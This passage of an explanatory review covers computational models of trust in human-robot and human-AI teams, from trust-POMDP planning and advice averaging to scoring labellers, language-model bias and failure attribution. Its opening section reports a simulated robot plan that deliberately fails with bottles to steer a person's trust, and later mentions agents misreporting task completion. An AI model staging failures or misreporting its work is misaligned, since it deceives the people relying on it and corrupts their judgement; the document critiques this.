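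The researchers then compared two robots, neither of which ever dropped anything. One ignored trust and started with the most valuable object, the glass. The trust-POMDP robot started with the bottles, which people had little reason to interfere with, and left the glass until last. Its teams scored significantly more points, both among 201 people online and among 20 working with a real robot arm. With the real arm, people working with the trust-POMDP robot stepped in 71% less often for the glass and never for the can. Average trust over the whole task was nearly the same for both robots, so the gain seems to have come from attempting the risky objects after trust had grown.

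Chen and colleagues also considered the opposite problem, of a person trusting the robot too much. In simulations with the fitted model, they set the robot's chance of dropping the glass at 90% and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. They also let the simulated robot fail on purpose, which no real participant saw a robot do. In the best plan, the robot started with the can to test the person's trust. If the simulated person let it continue, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles to make the person more likely to step in when it reached for the glass. If the person stepped in at the can, the robot had no need to fail on purpose. Across 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36 points, against −1.65 for a plan designed to maximise trust.

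A staged failure deceives the person. The simulated robot can handle bottles, but the person sees it drop them and may start doing work the robot could have done. The person is now right to be cautious about the glass but wrong about the robot's skill with bottles. The trust-POMDP has only one trust value for all the objects, so it cannot penalize this false belief. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that separate values might be more accurate.

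Deception also has a drawback that a task with five objects is too short to show. The method works only if people believe the failures are real, and Chen and colleagues assume that people don't expect the robot to deceive them. Once the relief coordinator learned that some errors were staged, they would find every later error harder to interpret.

In the plan's defence, the sealed bottles survive being dropped and the glass does not, so a small deception prevents a larger loss. Chen and colleagues also point out that their robot arm could not speak, whereas human teammates can explain what to expect of them. This defence does not apply to machines that can display a message. The relief team's classifier could put the coordinator on guard by showing a warning beside a picture of brown water, instead of mislabelling an easy field. The simulation did not compare staged failures with a warning,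 or with leaving the glass to the person, which would have lost no points.

### Averaging advice and averaging experience

The person at the table could only accept the robot's action or prevent it, but people can accept part of a machine's numerical estimate. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 89 people judged what percentage of a field of moving dots was blue. Participants made an estimate, saw a computer's recommendation, gave a second estimate and then learned the right answer. Someone who moved from 48% to 50% after seeing a recommendation of 52% had moved half of the way towards it, which the researchers recorded as a "weight of advice" of 0.5.

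Most participants gave the machine's advice the same weight however far it was from their own estimate, rather than trusting surprising advice less or taking it as a sign that their own judgement was poor. A fixed weighted average of the two estimates best described 63 of the 89 participants in the first part of the experiment and 50 in the last part. Averaging was the most common strategy, but only 36 people fitted this description in both parts.

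The weights changed with the machine's accuracy. The average weight was 0.57 while the recommendations were within 1.5 percentage points of the truth, and fell to 0.32 when the researchers allowed errors of up to 10 points. When the original accuracy returned, the average weight recovered only to 0.46. People would have done better to follow the machine more closely in this last part. Their unaided estimates had improved a little, which could have justified giving the machine less weight, but were still off by 2.75 points on average, compared with 0.75 for the machine. Their final estimates were also less accurate than in the first part.

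Love and colleagues' participants averaged two estimates of the same picture, not the machine's past results. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* discusses the delta rule, a standard account of how people might average past results. After each outcome, a person moves their estimate of the machine's reliability a fixed fraction of the way towards that outcome. With a fraction of 0.1, one failure lowers an estimate of 0.90 to 0.81. The result is an average of past outcomes that gives the most weight to recent ones, much like a reputation score with a forgetting factor.

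The evidence for the delta rule is mixed. In some experiments, people's estimates stayed constant and then jumped, whereas the rule predicts small, continual changes. Other researchers suspect the jumps appeared because changing an answer took more effort than leaving it alone. Under the rule, a failure also lowers an estimate of 0.90 by the same amount after 1,000 outcomes as after ten. Guo and Yang's participants mostly behaved differently, as their trust varied at first and then settled.

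A running average is nonetheless easy to compute and adapt. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) includes a version for AI assistants that multiplies each change in the estimate of the user's trust by the confidence the assistant displayed. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence therefore lowers the estimate more than one given with 55%.

### Adding a teammate's report

*Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) extends OPTIMo to one person with several robots by using a separate hidden value for the person's trust in each robot. In all these studies, people learned about a machine only from their own experience with it. A second person adds another source of information. For example, a labeller who has never used a classifier can ask a colleague who has.

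Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, present what they believe is the first mathematical model of trust for teams with several people and several robots. Its name stands for "trust inference and propagation". Each person has a separate beta curve for each robot, and two kinds of experience can change it. After working with the robot directly, a person updates the curve much as in Guo and Yang's earlier model:

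- new α = old α + s × p
- new β = old β + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of tasks in the session that the robot got right, and s and f are the person's weights for success and failure. After hearing a teammate's trust rating, the person updates the curve in another way:

- new α = old α + ŝ × T × max(0, R − t)
- new β = old β + f̂ × T × max(0, t − R)

R is the teammate's reported trust in the robot, t is the person's previous trust in it, and T is the person's trust in the teammate. The personal weights ŝ and f̂ set how strongly good and bad reports count. max(0, R − t) equals R − t when the reported trust is higher than the person's previous trust, and zero otherwise.

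Suppose a labeller's curve for a classifier has α = 6 and β = 4, which gives a trust of 0.60. A colleague reports a trust of 0.90 in the classifier, the labeller's trust in the colleague is 0.80, and ŝ is 5. Then α rises by 5 × 0.80 × 0.30 = 1.2, and the labeller's trust in the classifier becomes 7.2/11.2, or 0.64. If the colleague had reported 0.30 and f̂ was also 5, β would have risen by 1.2 and trust would have fallen to 0.54. If the labeller's trust in the colleague had been only 0.40, the report of 0.90 would have raised trust in the classifier to 0.62.

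If the colleague also reports 0.60, nothing changes in TIP, whereas an agreeing report would narrow the curve in the Beta reputation system. A TIP report is also a single number that doesn't show how much the colleague has used the classifier, so a colleague who has used it once counts as much as one who has used it for a month, unless the labeller trusts the two colleagues differently.

To test the model, Guo and colleagues recruited 15 pairs of people. Each pair completed 15 sessions of a simulated search for threats with two drones, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. In every session, each person worked with one randomly assigned drone and had three seconds to judge each of ten locations. They then saw how many correct choices they and the drone had made, rated the drone and sent the rating to their partner. After receiving the partner's rating, they rated the other drone and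 the partner.

The researchers fitted TIP to these ratings and compared it with a version that ignored partners' reports.

| Root-mean-square error | Drone with 90% accuracy | Drone with 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TIP | 0.057 | 0.082 |
| Direct experience only | 0.085 | 0.107 |

The improvement was statistically significant for both drones, which is good evidence that people changed their ratings in response to their partners' reports. It is weaker evidence for the exact equations, because the version without reports had to assume that trust in a drone stayed the same whenever the partner was using it. Almost any sensible rule for responding to reports would have beaten that version. TIP also had six adjustable numbers for each person and drone, while the simpler version had four, and the researchers measured the errors on the same ratings they had used to choose those numbers. Guo and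 Yang's earlier test was stricter because the model had to predict ratings that were not used to fit it.

TIP assumes that people express trust as one number and report it truthfully. Participants in the experiment were probably honest, because their bonuses depended on the pair's joint performance. The assumption of honesty would be much less safe in a team where a labeller's job depended on the classifier looking bad. Unlike TRAVOS, TIP does not check a witness's earlier reports. Its only protection against false reports is the person's general trust in the teammate, which, as in the Beta system, may have little to do with how well the teammate judges machines.

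Even an honest rating may come from a different kind of task. Predicting how trust carries over from one task to another requires a separate model, which TIP does not include.

### Using trust models to share out work

*Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Obi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trust models help a team divide its work well, which is a separate question from whether they predict trust accurately. The researchers simulated a search-and-rescue mission on a square 100 metres wide, with ten places to visit. Simulated people, drones and ground robots learned by trial and error when to move, work or wait. The researchers ran the mission with no trust model, with four models designed for one person and one robot (including OPTIMo and Guo and Yang's), with TIP, and with their own Expectation Confirmation Trust (ECT) model.

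ECT raises trust when a robot does better than expected and lowers it when the robot does worse. For example, a score of 0.8 raises trust if the expectation was 0.5 and lowers it if the expectation was 0.9. The model updates trust separately for competence, reliability and adaptability, and trust fades faster when performance is erratic.

| Share of tasks completed | 2 people, 2 robots | 5 people, 5 robots | 10 people, 10 robots |
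|---|---|---|---|
| No trust model | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Five earlier models | 0.19–0.20 | 0.39–0.41 | 0.60–0.64 |
| ECT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The earlier models made almost no difference to the share of tasks completed. Some teams using them finished sooner on average than the team without a trust model, although the times varied greatly from run to run. Measuring trust in each pair evidently did not help these teams decide how to share out the work.

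ECT's perfect scores are hard to attribute to its model of trust, because Obi and colleagues also gave ECT teams two advantages that the other teams lacked. ECT members had a rule for declining a task when another member was better suited to it, and they became more skilled with each success. ECT teams were active all the time, while the others were active only about 15% of the time. In the largest teams, ECT members travelled more than six times as far as the others, and their collision rate was 42.8, compared with at most 13.6 for any other model. A fairer test would give every model the same rules for declining tasks and gaining skill.

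The simulation also had no human participants. ECT gave every member the same starting trust of 0.7 and calculated the rest, so the results don't show whether its values resemble the trust people would feel. Kalluri (2026) notes in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* that nobody has systematically checked either TIP or ECT against the pooled results of experiments on trust in robots.

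Kalluri's simulation produced its highest trust, 73 out of 100, in a scenario with an unreliable robot that completed a third of its tasks. The most productive scenario had the lowest trust, 38. This is a reason not to treat high trust as a sign of a good team, but the simulation may not describe real teams. Pooled experiments suggest that failures move trust about 1.5 times as much as successes, while in Kalluri's scenarios they moved it only 0.07 to 0.55 times as much.

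### Experiments on trust within teams

TIP gives a person one trust value for each teammate but none for the team as a whole. Psychologists have instead varied who is in a team and asked its members how they feel. Georganta and Ulfert (2024) ran two such experiments in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, which Hedrih (2024) summarises in *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds*.

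The first experiment involved 494 people in teams of two. They imagined working for a smartphone company, one as a designer and the other as a software developer, and prepared to persuade its chief executive to pay for a new fitness app. Some participants believed their teammate was human, and others believed it was an AI. The "AI" was actually another participant who had practised communicating like one. The second experiment had 318 new participants and added a marketing expert to each team.

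In the teams of two, people reported more trust in a human teammate than in a supposed AI, and designers identified slightly less with a team that included an AI. In the teams of three, trust did not differ between all-human teams and those with a supposed AI. Performance was similar throughout.

Georganta and Ulfert did not assign people at random to small or large teams within one experiment, and the larger teams also had an extra role, so we can't conclude from their results that larger teams make people more comfortable with AI. The second experiment also had fewer participants, which made small differences harder to detect. Because a person played the AI, the experiments measured reactions to a label and a style of communication. A model like Guo and Yang's would treat such reactions as part of a person's starting trust, before the machine has succeeded or failed at anything.

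A third member may also change how the others see the machine. In *You, Me, and the AI*, Erengin and colleagues propose that an employee's trust in an AI teammate depends both on how trustworthy a human colleague finds it and on how that colleague behaves towards it. TIP leaves out the behaviour, because its human teammates influence each other only through the ratings they report. If a labeller rates the classifier at 0.9 but rechecks every rooftop it has labelled, a colleague at the next desk will see this, while TIP will record only the rating.

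## How can a machine judge the people it works with?

The planning agent needs to know how far it can trust a labeller, and it can't infer this from how much the labeller trusts the classifier. When two labellers disagree about an image, the agent must decide whose answer to use, usually without knowing the correct one. It may also have to decide who should label the next batch, which depends on what people are willing to do as well as what they can do.

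### Learning each person's pattern of mistakes

A majority vote cannot settle a disagreement between two people, and weighting their votes by accuracy doesn't help if both are equally accurate. Bayesian label aggregation uses more detail by estimating a confusion matrix for each person, which records how often that person gives each label to images of each true kind.

Suppose Ana and Ben have these records:

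| | Flooded images labelled correctly | Dry images labelled correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 98% | 62% | 80% |
| Ben | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Ana almost never misses a flood, but she often mistakes dry ground for water. Assume that half of all images show floods and that the two labellers err independently. If Ana answers "dry" and Ben answers "flooded", the chance of these answers is 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016 for a flooded image and 0.62 × 0.20 = 0.124 for a dry one. The probability that the image is dry is therefore 0.124/0.140, or 89%. If Ana answers "flooded" and Ben answers "dry", the same calculation gives a 61% probability that it is dry. An agent that knew only their average accuracy would treat both disagreements as ties.

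The agent rarely has the true labels, so it must estimate them together with the matrices. It can start by assuming that the most common answer for each image is probably right. It then uses those answers to estimate everyone's matrix, uses the matrices to revise the answers, and repeats both steps until the results settle. A Bayesian version also tracks how uncertain each entry in a matrix is, so a short record has less influence. Unlike TRAVOS, the Bayesian version can learn from a labeller who reliably gives the wrong answer, by reversing that answer.

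Someone who has labelled only five images provides too little evidence to estimate a confusion matrix. *Community-Based Bayesian Aggregation Models for Crowdsourcing* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2014) therefore assumes that labellers belong to a few types, each with its own typical mistakes. The model infers which type a newcomer resembles and uses that type's pattern of mistakes to fill the gaps in their record. On real crowdsourcing data, it needed on average about half as much data as earlier methods to pass 90% accuracy.

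These methods infer the truth largely from agreement among labellers. If nearly everyone mistakes brown water for a ploughed field, the model will accept the mistake and rate the one labeller who noticed the water as less reliable. A matrix also doesn't show why people make errors. Ana may be unable to tell wet tarmac from a flood, or she may report doubtful cases as floods because she thinks a lost parcel is worse than a delayed one. Training would help in the first case, but in the second somebody should ask whether she is right about which outcome is worse.

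### From visible behaviour to hidden qualities

Carolina Centeio Jorge, working with Myrthe Tielman and Catholijn Jonker at Delft University of Technology, has tried to give machines a model of such reasons. *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, 2026) calls a person's hidden qualities, such as skill or commitment, krypta, and the behaviour that gives clues to them manifesta. A machine cannot observe commitment, for example, but it can observe that someone is always on time. From such clues it forms beliefs about the person's competence and willingness, the two beliefs that Castelfranchi and Falcone consider central to trust.

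Each belief about a person applies to one task in one set of conditions. *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that ability may be all that matters on an assembly line, while a rescue can involve moral decisions and so require integrity too. The dissertation formalizes this as a weighted sum of beliefs about a person's qualities, with weights that depend on the task and its surroundings. If success depends only on being somewhere on time, punctuality can have all the weight.

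A decision to rely on someone also depends on risk. A rescuer with no time to spare may ask a helper who might be unreliable to carry a victim, because waiting for a better helper would be more dangerous.

The person's trust in the machine complicates the estimate further. Centeio Jorge gives the example of a car that instructs its driver and takes control in an emergency. To predict whether the driver will obey an instruction not to change lanes, the car must estimate how much the driver trusts its instructions. A driver who ignores the instruction may be a good driver who doesn't trust the car.

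### Why competence and willingness need separate estimates

Castelfranchi and Falcone objected that a single score hides the causes of a person's errors. One possible cause is disagreement with the plan. Suppose a tired expert, an untrained volunteer and a skilled labeller have each got 30 of their last 40 rooftop images right. All three would get the same score, but the skilled labeller is paying little attention to rooftops because they think the team should be surveying the next valley.

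The expert needs sleep, the volunteer needs training, and the dissenter needs a conversation with the coordinator, who might discover that the next valley really is more urgent. If the agent instead gave the dissenter fewer rooftops, nobody would hear the argument against the plan.

Combining the two beliefs too early hides these differences again. The robot in *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?* (Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025) adds its belief in a person's competence to its belief in their willingness. A competence of 0.6 and a willingness of −0.2 give a trust of 0.4, and so do a competence of −0.2 and a willingness of 0.6. The sum may be enough to decide whether to hand over a task, but the robot needs the separate numbers to choose what help to offer.

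Scores for competence and willingness are still a crude description of a person. They don't show whether competence is low only until the person sleeps, or whether low willingness comes from principled disagreement or laziness. More detailed records could help, since the expert's errors should increase during the shift, while the volunteer's should be concentrated in difficult images. Centeio Jorge also recommends asking people directly about their competence and willingness, which would often be quicker, although a labeller who fears losing work has a reason to exaggerate both.

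### Experiments with simulated teams

The Delft researchers first looked for useful manifesta in a simulated supermarket, where 54 people spent ten minutes fetching products for two simple software agents. Participants chose which agent to help, and they could give up or falsely report collecting a product. The researchers treated speed as a sign of ability, favouritism towards one agent as a sign of benevolence, and lies and abandoned tasks as signs of low integrity.

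Almost nobody lied or gave up, so the experiment revealed little about integrity. People's overall ratings of their own trustworthiness correlated at 0.5 with the share of one agent's requests they fulfilled. Their self-ratings on the separate qualities correlated with behaviour at 0.3 at most. Nobody knew the participants' true benevolence or integrity, so either the ratings or the behavioural measures could have been inaccurate. When asked about their strategy, most said they had tried to collect as many products as possible, and about half said they had picked easy ones. Centeio Jorge concluded that willingness in such tasks depends more on what a person expects to gain or lose than on their relationship with the machine.

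Willingness can also depend on how well the machine does its job. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023), 54 people moved boxes with a simulated robot in two games. For half of them, the robot began breaking and misplacing boxes in the second game. Their average time to answer its calls for help rose from 15 seconds to 30, while the other group's fell from 12 to 7. The difference was statistically significant but small relative to the variation between people, and other behavioural measures, such as how often people asked for help, showed no significant effect. Even so, a robot that rates people as unwilling because they reply slowly could be marking them down for its own failures.

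The next experiment tested whether a robot should consider willingness when it divides the work. In a simulated search-and-rescue mission, 72 people worked with two robots in turn to rescue victims from four areas, two of them flooded. Water slowed people down and set off a repetitive beep. To make sure that willingness varied, the researchers also told participants to imagine that they disliked the water. One robot assigned people the kinds of area they had said they were most willing to enter. The other gave everybody the same mixture of dry and flooded areas.

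Participants who could edit the plans made an average of 0.37 changes to the first robot's plan and 1.20 to the second's. Among the 64 people whose willingness varied between areas, 56% preferred to work with the first robot again and 25% preferred the second. But they rated the two robots almost equally on trust and teamwork, and every team rescued all the victims with both robots. Letting people edit the plan had a clearer practical effect, as those teams finished about 19 seconds sooner.

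Most participants ranked achieving all the goals first, speed second and their own willingness third. Many added that willingness should count for less when the stakes were higher, and on average they thought it mattered more over a year of missions than in a single mission. For a five-day flood response, this suggests putting competence first and using preferences to choose between equally good plans. The robot asked people for their preferences, so the experiment does not show that a machine can infer them from behaviour.

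### Telling people how much the machine trusts them

In the other search-and-rescue experiment, Centeio Jorge and colleagues had 120 people work with a simulated robot that updated its trust in them as they searched rooms, cleared obstacles and rescued victims. Its beliefs about each person's competence and willingness started at 0 and rose or fell in steps of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. For example, its trust fell when someone promised to help with an obstacle but didn't turn up. One group received no information about this trust, and another saw only a bar chart of it. The other four groups also received explanations, in text or graphics, either during the mission or in summaries.

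Participants' trust in the robot averaged 3.66 out of 5 when they had no information about its trust in them, and between 4.09 and 4.24 when they were given explanations. Satisfaction was also higher with explanations, at 4.28 to 4.51 compared with 3.79. The bar chart alone made no significant difference to either measure. The experiment is weak evidence that the explanations themselves made the difference, because the bar chart did not do significantly worse than they did, and because the five ways of showing the robot's trust, each built by a different student, differed in several respects at once.

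The robot's final belief in people's competence was about 0.8 in three of the groups that could see its trust, including the one shown only a bar chart, compared with 0.66 in the group that received no information. People in these three groups may have worked better, or they may have learned which actions raised the robot's trust. Announcing a search, for instance, raised it before the person had searched anything. The groups did not differ significantly in cooperation or in compliance with the robot's suggestions.

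Most participants behaved well, so the robot seldom had to tell anyone that it distrusted them. Most were aged 18 to 24 and had a background in computer science. An experienced labeller might react very differently if a planning agent said it no longer trusted them to label rooftops.

### How language models trust people

A planning agent built on a language model might judge people even if no one programmed it to keep a trust score. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) studied this implicit trust in three OpenAI models and two Google models, running 43,200 simulations and giving the same scenarios to 1,000 people. The scenarios varied a person's age, gender and religion, and whether their competence, benevolence and integrity were high or low. The model or participant rated the person as a manager, or decided how much to lend or donate to them,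 how many days to travel with them as a guide, or how many hours to leave children with them.

The table shows how strongly the perceived level of each quality correlated with trust. The ranges cover the five models.

| Scenario | Competence: models | Competence: people | Benevolence: models | Benevolence: people | Integrity: models | Integrity: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 0.45–0.64 | 0.68 | 0.30–0.63 | 0.53 | 0.62–0.75 | 0.73 |
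| Loan | 0.36–0.61 | 0.18 | 0.02–0.41 | 0.01 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.11 |
| Donation | 0.19–0.37 | 0.02 | 0.04–0.34 | −0.05 | 0.09–0.36 | 0.02 |
| Trip guide | 0.40–0.61 | 0.47 | 0.25–0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.45 |
| Babysitter | 0.60–0.86 | 0.48 | 0.51–0.72 | 0.37 | 0.66–0.86 | 0.43 |

Competence and integrity usually affected the judgments of both models and people more than benevolence did. The models' judgments matched the descriptions much more closely than people's did in decisions about loans, donations and babysitters, but not in ratings of managers. Part of this difference may come from the study design, because repeated runs of one model vary less than the answers of many different people.

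People who thought someone competent also tended to think them kind and honest. The models' ratings of these three qualities were less closely linked. This could be useful in a relief team, where a friendly labeller may be inaccurate, but it could also mean only that the models match each phrase in a description to its own rating. In the loan scenario, most models lent less to a kinder applicant when competence and honesty were held constant.

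The models showed stronger demographic bias than people did, mainly in decisions about money. Most models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman with the same description. Describing the applicant as Jewish raised the loan by roughly $2,000 to $14,000, depending on the model. Being 60 rather than 20 raised some donations by up to $1,700. Most models showed little such bias in the manager scenario, so a developer who tested only that scenario could have wrongly concluded that the models were fair.

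Lerman and Dover compared the models with people rather than with the truth, because nobody knew which of the invented applicants would repay their loans. The models also read a description of each person, whereas the planning agent would have to infer a labeller's qualities from their work. The five models differed so much that newer ones would need their own tests. A sensible check would be to change only a labeller's name, age or gender in the planning agent's input and see whether its assignments change.

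### The case against scoring people

People have good reason to worry about such judgements. Centeio Jorge notes that people fear losing jobs or being denied loans if they are classed as untrustworthy. Judging willingness may also require close surveillance, since every pause and unanswered message could help a machine tell tiredness from reluctance.

A machine's record of a person can easily be wrong. If a participant in the 120-person experiment reported a critically injured victim who was not there, the robot accused them of lying and cut its beliefs in both their competence and their willingness by 0.4. It would have made the same accusation against someone who had honestly confused two rooms. The robot explained why its trust had fallen, but people could answer only with preset phrases about searching, helping and rescuing, so they could not dispute the accusation. A mistaken record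 can also persist, because a labeller who is no longer given rooftops to label cannot show that they are good at labelling them.

One argument for letting machines judge their teammates is that ignoring differences between people can be dangerous. Centeio Jorge and colleagues imagine a pilot who is sure they can fly in fog and an artificial copilot that correctly believes they can't. A copilot that made no such judgement would not call for help. Human teammates also judge each other constantly, often on worse evidence. And people can at least inspect a machine's explicit beliefs, which is an advantage over a language model whose preference for male borrowers appears only after thousands of simulations.

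These replies justify estimating a person's competence at the task better than they justify estimating character. The planning agent can combine labels without judging anyone's honesty, using only a confusion matrix for each labeller, which it could store under a code number and delete after the mission. Inspection helps only if somebody has the power to correct a mistake. Calling the estimate "reliability" and keeping the word "trust" for people, as some researchers would prefer, doesn't help a labeller who loses work because of a false score.

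### What European law says

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited some forms of social scoring. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over time from their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. It should be lawful to give less weight to a labeller's answers about rooftops because those answers are often wrong, but passing the labeller's score to a bank that is considering them for a mortgage could break the rule.

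The Act allows AI systems to evaluate workers but treats much of this evaluation as high-risk. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes systems that assign tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A planning agent that assigned images to paid labellers according to its estimates of their willingness would probably count as high-risk. The Act requires risk management, suitable data and human oversight for high-risk systems, and employers must tell workers before using one on them.

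These high-risk duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and took effect on 2 August 2026. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

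*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the high-risk rules are excessive and that the amendment mainly delayed them without fixing them. The delay means that a labeller with a false score must wait another year for the Act's protections. EU data-protection law already gives people a right to see their personal data and have errors corrected, but a labeller can use that right only if they know the score exists.

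## What should one error do to a teammate's score?

A false score often starts when someone attributes an error to the wrong member. A team has to find out which member made an error before it can decide how far the error should lower a score.

### Finding the member at fault

Take three stages of the relief team's work. The drone sends a usable image 95% of the time, the classifier labels it correctly 90% of the time, and the planning agent picks a safe drop point 80% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the delivery, the team succeeds 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 68.4% of the time and fails 31.6% of the time.

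After a failed delivery, the probability that a given stage was at fault is its own error rate divided by the team's failure rate. This is 0.05/0.316 = 0.16 for the drone, 0.10/0.316 = 0.32 for the classifier and 0.20/0.316 = 0.63 for the planning agent. These probabilities add up to more than 1 because about one in ten failed deliveries contains more than one error.

The table compares three ways of charging these failures over 1,000 deliveries.

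| | Drone | Classifier | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual errors | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Charge everyone | 316 | 316 | 316 |
| Charge only the last member | 0 | 0 | 316 |
| Divide each failure by probability of fault | 50 | 100 | 200 |

Blaming all three members gives each a score of about 0.68, so the drone looks no better than the planning agent. Blaming only the last member gives the drone and the classifier perfect scores, and lowers the planning agent's score for 116 failures it did not cause. Installing a better classifier would then raise the planning agent's score, although the agent's own work had not changed.

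Dividing the blame for each failure according to probability gives the right totals, but it requires the reliabilities that the scores are supposed to estimate. Suppose a model starts by assuming that all three members are equally reliable. A reliability of 0.88 each also produces a success rate of 68%, so the model would assign each member 0.38 of every failure and never correct the mistake.

The team therefore needs other evidence. It can inspect a sample of images and labels before they reach the next stage, or replace a member and compare success rates. If a new planning agent raised the success rate from 68% to 81%, the old one must have been about 0.84 times as reliable as the new one.

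Developers of teams of language-model agents, which divide up a task and pass messages to each other, have the same difficulty. Their methods usually look for one culprit but define it differently. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the task. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later member was supposed to catch an error and missed it, the paper assigns the blame to that member.

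Suppose the classifier labels a flooded field "dry" and a labeller, whose job is to check, confirms it. The rule of the earliest correction assigns the error to the classifier, because correcting its label would have prevented the mistake, while the other rule assigns it to the labeller. Either answer could help a developer decide what to fix, but a reputation score has to count both errors, since the classifier failed at labelling and the labeller failed at checking. *ASCon* (2026) defines the problem in a way that suits reputation scores better, because it allows several agents to be at fault, each with its own faulty steps and types of failure.

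Looking for a single correction that would have saved the parcel also fails when two errors are each enough to lose it. If the image was blurred and the planning agent would have chosen a bad drop point even with a clear image, the parcel would still have been lost after correcting either error alone, so neither counts as decisive.

### Recording who did what

Provenance tracking records which person or program produced each piece of data, and from what inputs. The records form a graph whose arrows show what depended on what. An investigator can start at a lost parcel, follow the arrows back through the drop point and the label to the original image, and ignore the hundreds of images that played no part. Ramchurn and colleagues discuss provenance tracking as a possible audit trail for mixed teams.

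*PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the method to AI agents by recording their prompts, responses and calls to language models, so that users can trace where wrong data began and how it spread. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a team in which one scientist gave high-level guidance while agents took measurements, analysed them and decided what to do next. Complete logs of all messages among the scientist and agents showed how the team had divided responsibilities.

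Errors are easier to trace when a team records inputs as well as outputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and asked a language-model agent to find the source of each failure. With complete records, it identified the right component 66% of the time and the exact step 30% of the time. With outputs alone, it did so 54% and 17% of the time. The agent had also seen the correct final answer, which a real team may not have. Without that answer, complete records gave 59% and 26%. Human experts also disagreed at times before they discussed the difficult cases.

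On two older sets of failures, Liao and colleagues' method identified the right agent in 67% to 74% of cases and the right step in 33% to 50%. It used GPT-4o, an old model, but three newer open-weight models did worse with the same method.

These error rates are high enough to distort scores. Of the relief team's 316 failures, 283 contain a single error: 36 by the drone, 76 by the classifier and 171 by the planning agent. If software names the right member 66% of the time and divides its mistakes evenly between the other two, it will attribute 66 failures to the drone, 85 to the classifier and 132 to the planning agent. This nearly doubles the count for the drone, the most reliable member, and cuts the count for the planning agent, the least reliable, by almost a quarter.

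Better software would help, but some problems are in the records themselves. Ramchurn and colleagues warn that the analysis breaks down in large systems that produce a lot of data every second, and that some of the data may be in proprietary databases. A summary would be easier to use, but people have to be able to check it and trace it back to the cause. Otherwise it only makes the system harder to understand.

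A graph may also show what happened without showing why. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) notes that conventional records can show that one task used another's output, but not why a program took that route. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) points out that an agent can take the right action while relying on an expired permission, and that an agent's report that a task is complete does not prove it. A labeller's record may contain the click and the image but not what the labeller noticed. *AgentTrails* (2026), which reconstructs these graphs from agents' logs, says that the field lacks benchmarks with known right answers for testing them.

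Good records can also protect a member from blame. Miles and Griffiths observe in *Incorporating Mitigating Circumstances into Reputation Assessment* that an honest bad review may predict future work poorly if circumstances have changed. If the planning agent failed on Monday because of an outdated map that the team has since replaced, that failure is weak evidence of how the agent will perform on Friday.

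Members may not want to disclose such circumstances, however, because of the cost and effort involved, as Barakat, Mahmoud and colleagues note in *Reputation-based Provider Incentivisation for Provenance Provision*. In the later *A Reputation-based Framework for Honest Provenance Reporting*, Barakat, Taylor and colleagues (2021) make truthful reporting of circumstances count towards the score. They compared this design with FIRE in simulation.

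### Four kinds of error

Even when the team knows who made an error, it needs to know what kind of error it was.

| Kind of error | Example | What to expect next |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A labeller who can see the water clicks "dry" by accident | Occasional errors on any image |
| Limit of ability | The classifier cannot tell brown water from a ploughed field | The same error on most similar images |
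| Misread instruction | A labeller asked to mark "blocked" roads leaves out flooded ones | Errors until somebody clarifies the instruction |
| Deliberate deviation | A labeller marks every rooftop "dry" to finish early | Errors when nobody is likely to check |

Suppose four members, one for each row, each have 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones. All four have a beta score of 0.79, which predicts about four errors in the next 20 images. The member who makes slips may well make four. If the next 20 images all show brown water, the classifier could get every one wrong. The labeller who misread the instruction may make no more errors once somebody explains it. How many errors the labeller in a hurry makes will depend on supervision.

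Some simple tests can separate these cases, which a failure count cannot do. A person who sees the same image again will usually correct a slip but repeat an error caused by a limit of ability. If a teammate misreads an instruction, the team should also check the wording, because the writer may be at fault. When agents get stuck in a loop, Liao and colleagues' software checks whether an instruction was unclear or wrong, or whether an agent failed to follow a valid one.

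Deliberate deviation is the hardest to establish because it depends on motive. The simulated rescue robot treated every false report of a victim as a lie without establishing motive.

Each kind of error justifies a different change to the score. A slip should count as one ordinary failure. A limit of ability should lower the score for similar tasks but not for others. A misreading of an unclear instruction should lower the score little or not at all once somebody has corrected it. Proof that a member deviated deliberately is a reason to doubt their work on other tasks, including work that nobody has checked.

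### How AI agents react to a teammate's errors

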